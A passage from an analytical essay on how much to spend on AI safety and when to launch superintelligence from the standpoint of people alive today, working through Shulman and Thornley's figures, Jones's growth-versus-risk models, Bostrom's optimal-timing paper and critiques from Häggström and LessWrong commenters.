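Another obstacle is that if the United States pays for research that makes AI safer, every country benefits, so others may wait for it to pay. But countries can share the cost. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

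A later extension of Jones's model adds some concern for foreigners. It infers how much a country values strangers' lives from what it already gives in life-saving foreign aid, and applies that value to everyone whom AI safety would protect. This more than doubles the justified spending, from 1.8% of GDP on one of Jones's simpler estimates to 4%. If the benefits double, the break-even probability halves. (The 1.8% is really a share of one year's consumption, so over a ten-year period it comes to about 0.18% a year.)

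One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, feared that a government spending $100 billion a year could do more harm than one spending nothing.

### Why a donor needs a different comparison

Eli Lifland, who made the 2022 comparison of causes in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, responds to arguments like Shulman and Thornley's by saying that a donor should compare AI work with the best option anywhere. A donor to GiveWell's charities has already decided to help strangers and can send the money to whichever country it helps most, so what Americans would pay for their own safety is irrelevant to that choice. The extension of Jones's model gives the same result at its limit, where someone cares about everyone equally and so should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

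On Shulman and Thornley's own figures, a programme can be well worth a government's money and still be the wrong place for a near-termist's donation. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves, on average, 5 million lives worldwide. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about 18 times the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention and too expensive even to count as competitive. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, which is still more than three times the cost through malaria prevention.

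A donor may do better by trying to influence the government's budget. Suppose $1 million of advocacy has a 1% chance of moving $1 billion of public money into measures this effective. Each donated dollar then moves $10 on average, and the donor's cost per life falls from $80,000 to $8,000, or from $16,000 to $1,600. This calculation leaves out the good the government would otherwise have done with the money, and the 1% is as much a guess as the effect of the measures.

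## When does concern for living people favour faster AI instead?

The thresholds so far include only the harm AI might do to people alive today. But safe AI might also benefit them by speeding up medical research enough to cure most diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. If so, someone who dies of cancer the year before safe AI arrives loses about as much as someone killed by an AI catastrophe. A near-termist therefore has to weigh the deaths that postponing AI would allow against those that the extra time might prevent.

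Bostrom works through this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette as others often do, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

### Launching now or never

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Let m be the average number of years people have left without it, M the number they would have if it turned out safe, and p the conditional risk that it kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × M is greater than m, which means

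p < 1 − m/M

Bostrom sets m at 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. For M, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Using the UN-based figure of 44.8 remaining life-years for m hardly changes this limit.

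The limit depends mostly on M. If safe AI added only 20 years, M would be 60 and the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The limit also depends on whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years of expected life are worth about 18. The next table shows the results with and without discounting for a reader who isn't sure that safe AI would extend lives at all. It uses Bostrom's inputs and assumes that, if AI doesn't bring 1,400-year lives, people live as long as they would have without it.

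| Chance that safe AI brings 1,400-year lives | Risk limit, no discounting | Risk limit, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, even a 1% chance of very long lives seems to justify a 25% chance of killing everyone, but discounting reduces that to less than 1%. Someone who finds the 97% figure absurd could therefore reject the assumption about medicine, the equal weight given to years a millennium away, or both.

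### Longer lives or higher incomes?

AI might also make people much richer, but that is a far weaker reason to accept the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how good any amount of wealth can make a life.

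| What AI brings | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 2 | Highest risk worth taking, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If we solve the model with longer lives but no extra growth, the limits are about 26% and 25%, so faster growth adds only a few percentage points. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction and don't lose value the way extra income does.

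If γ is close to 1, though, growth alone justifies a risk of 35%. If γ is 1 or less, the prospect of infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this last result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes a γ above 1.

His model also counts people who will be born later. With very little discounting, the limit for AI that brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate rises above 90%, because many future generations would live longer too. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, less discounting lowers the limit, since more of the future is at stake.

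### What does a one-year delay cost?

Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up forever, so the harm from a short delay matters more than the harm from never launching. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe AI would give all the survivors very long lives, a one-year delay means that 0.75% of the people who could have benefited die before it arrives. To make up for those deaths, the delay has to raise everyone else's chance of surviving the launch by about the same proportion. If the risk of catastrophe given a launch is 10%, the delay has to lower it to about 9.3%.

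The required reduction is smaller if AI adds fewer years, because those who die during the delay miss less. Delay also has a small benefit even if AI gets no safer, since a catastrophe that is coming anyway will come a year later. Suppose that a share h of people die each year, that they have L years left on average, and that safe AI would add G years to each life. The risk then has to fall by roughly

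(h × (1 − p) × G − p) / (L + G)

With h at 0.75% and L at 44.8 years, this gives the following reductions, in percentage points:

| Years that safe AI adds | 1% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.05 | none | none |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | none |
| 1,355 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"None" means that a year's delay is worthwhile even if nobody uses it to make AI safer. At a 10% risk, this is true whenever safe AI would add less than about 15 years to people's lives.

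On the bottom row's assumptions, someone who thinks the risk is 1% should support a year's delay only if it removes nearly three quarters of the risk. At a 10% risk, the delay has to remove about a fifteenth, and at 50%, less than a hundredth. So two people who both expect AI to cure ageing can disagree about a pause because one thinks AI is more dangerous than the other does.

### When is the best time to launch?

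In Bostrom's timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. It pays to wait until another year would cost as much in ordinary deaths as it gains in safety. If h is the yearly death rate and k is the rate at which the risk shrinks, that happens when the risk has fallen to

p = (h − 1/M) / (h + k)

Bostrom uses a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match his assumption of 40 years of remaining life. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (k = 0.105), the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 10%, it is best to launch immediately.

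Very fast and very slow research both favour a short wait. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years when research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, because the job is soon done. When research removes only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that it is better to launch at once. (Bostrom's results contain one error here. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he gives a wait of 14.3 years, but a commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

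The 2.5% death rate is a bigger problem because it has people dying far too soon, even though it gives roughly the right average lifespan. At that rate, half of today's population would be dead within 28 years, compared with 45 years in UN data. Putting UN survival figures into the same model raises the optimal delay from eight months to about nine years for a risk that starts at 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 16 for one that starts at 50%. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore comes partly from a death rate that is about three times too high in the first years.

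Under presentism, a planner who repeats the calculation every year will include the children born since, which keeps the average death rate low. For the risk that starts at 20%, she would end up waiting about 11 years instead of nine.

Bostrom then adds more assumptions one at a time, so each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The results are his own, and all assume the 2.5% death rate and research that removes 10% of the risk a year.

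| Assumption | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400-year lives | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | launch now | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years lose value | launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because the centuries people stand to gain count for less. A better life after AI shortens it because each year of waiting is then a year of worse life. The last row reflects ordinary caution. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that they value the second 40 years less than the first. That makes them less willing to gamble on very long lives, though in this model it changes the wait by only a year or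 two.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study a finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI becomes possible in five years, and until then research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Once the system is finished, research removes 30% of the remaining risk in under four months and a quarter of the rest in the following year. Research therefore removes about twice as large a share of the remaining risk in those sixteen months as in the five years before them.

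If developers could choose their own pace in this scenario, the best plan would be to skip the five years, build AGI immediately and then pause for about 16 months. This holds whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%, although at 50% they would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But he chose the rates of progress himself, and nobody has measured them. If most of the useful work has to be done before AGI exists, the argument for hurrying towards it no longer holds.

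With better ordinary medicine, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer one could be worthwhile. If the initial risk is 50% and death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI becomes possible, the best pause in the same scenario grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. If the world instead became more dangerous at that point, for example because weaker AI helped people make biological weapons, the best pause might be shorter. With an initial risk of 20%, doubling the ordinary death rate cuts the best pause from about nine months to under four.

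A pause can also go wrong. Companies might move the work to less careful countries, or governments might exempt their armed forces. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. The pause might also never end. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

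### Who gains from an early launch?

The best launch date depends on a person's age. At the world survival rates used earlier, a 60-year-old has a 22% chance of living another 30 years. If superintelligence would cure ageing, launching it today at a 50% risk of catastrophe gives her better odds of survival than waiting 30 years for a perfectly safe version. A 20-year-old has a 94% chance of living that long, so he should prefer to wait unless the risk today is below about 6%.

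People who are poor or seriously ill also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that the best launch date is therefore earlier on ethical views that give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this doesn't fully make up for their lower life expectancy.

This conclusion would reverse if about 70 years made a full life and living much longer added little. The old would then have little to gain, while the young could still lose decades of life. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

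### Safer AI or later AI?

Making AI safer without changing its date and postponing AI are different policies, and the prospect of longer lives affects them differently.

Lowering the risk of catastrophe is more valuable if safe AI would greatly extend people's lives. A reduction of one percentage point saves an average of about 0.45 years per person if people have 44.8 years left, but 14 years if safe AI would give them 1,400. The comparison with malaria prevention changes much less, because a child saved from malaria might live to benefit from the same medicine. If everyone who survives gets an equally long life, the comparison depends on the number of lives saved. In the base case, where $3 billion removes 1% of the risk, this lowers the break-even probability for a catastrophe in 45 years to about 1.6%, from 4.8% when counting ordinary years of life. People who expect AI late but think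 it will cure ageing therefore have a stronger reason to fund safety work than the earlier life-year thresholds imply.

Delaying AI is harder to justify than making it safer without delay. Suppose that the conditional risk is 10% and that safe AI would give people 1,400 years of life. Better testing that lowers the risk to 9% without delaying AI would gain about 14 years per person, while a law that delays AI by a year without making it safer would lose about nine. If the testing takes a year, the net gain is about five years. A near-termist could therefore support funding safety tests and oppose a general slowdown, but still accept a year's delay for tests that work this well.

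Safety work may also bring the launch forward. Suppose a developer follows Bostrom's formula and launches when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. A discovery that immediately halves a 50% risk shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 2.8. People alive today gain because fewer of them die waiting, but the chance of extinction at launch is still 18.6%. Binder (2021) similarly argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

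### Will safe AI extend everyone's life?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström fiercely criticises Bostrom's paper but grants that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if superintelligence is aligned (has the goals its makers intended). Commenters on the forum LessWrong were less willing to accept this.

One asked who would get the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and launching would be worth a risk of only about one in 100,000. If a tenth of people got it, the highest acceptable risk, without discounting, would be 77%, the same as for a 10% chance that everyone got it. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit, which the average doesn't show.

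Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled the AI, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Technology that could greatly extend good lives could also extend miserable ones, so even a modest chance of this would count heavily against launching.

Several people asked why superintelligence should be the only route to longer lives. One complained that Bostrom tests what would happen if death rates fell without it but never estimates how likely that is. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on slowing ageing or on cryonics would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. But he noted that ageing research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks there is a reasonable chance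 that present methods already preserve people well enough.

### Is life expectancy the right thing to maximise?

Häggström doubts that people would accept risks close to those in the model. He expects that an ordinary person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

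Jan Kulveit, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that besides years of healthy life, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A presentist can count these wishes, since living people have them. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

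Wanting to help future generations could change the best launch date a great deal. A commenter recalculated the best dates for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to do so. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk at launch would fall from almost 19% to about 6%.

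Another participant, Habryka, called the person-affecting approach "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for society's decisions. He said that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have risked humanity's future for even a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the approach as a complete account of ethics, and that it is normal in philosophy to work out what one part of a complicated view implies. He added that governments do much more for their present citizens than for all the people who might ever live. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

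Bostrom notes that the 97% can also mean the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. A critic pointed out that the simplest model would then justify killing 97% of humanity, for certain, to give the remaining 3% slightly more than 1,400 years of life each. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when average life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people to benefit others may be wrong for other reasons. Jones acknowledges the same limitation in his own model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He says that many people see these as different, which could lead to more conservative limits.

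### Could near-termism create accelerationists?

MacAskill warned in 2022 that slower AI progress could end the agreement between near-termists and longtermists. The prospect of life extension could also end it. People who campaign for AI safety because they want to keep living may decide, as they age or as the risk seems to fall, that launching AI early gives them a better chance of that.

At least one participant in the LessWrong discussion, who puts substantial weight on person-affecting views, argues that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of people by delaying medical progress, including the forum's readers and their parents. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* also challenges the idea that a risk to humanity's existence should exempt AI from the tools used to judge other policies, such as housing or medical policy.

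Häggström fears that Bostrom's paper will encourage company leaders who already want to go faster. Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and some of its results favour waiting. Even with the high death rate he assumes, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait more than nine years. Someone who cares only about living people and thinks AI is that dangerous still has good reason to slow it down, provided the extra years make it safer.
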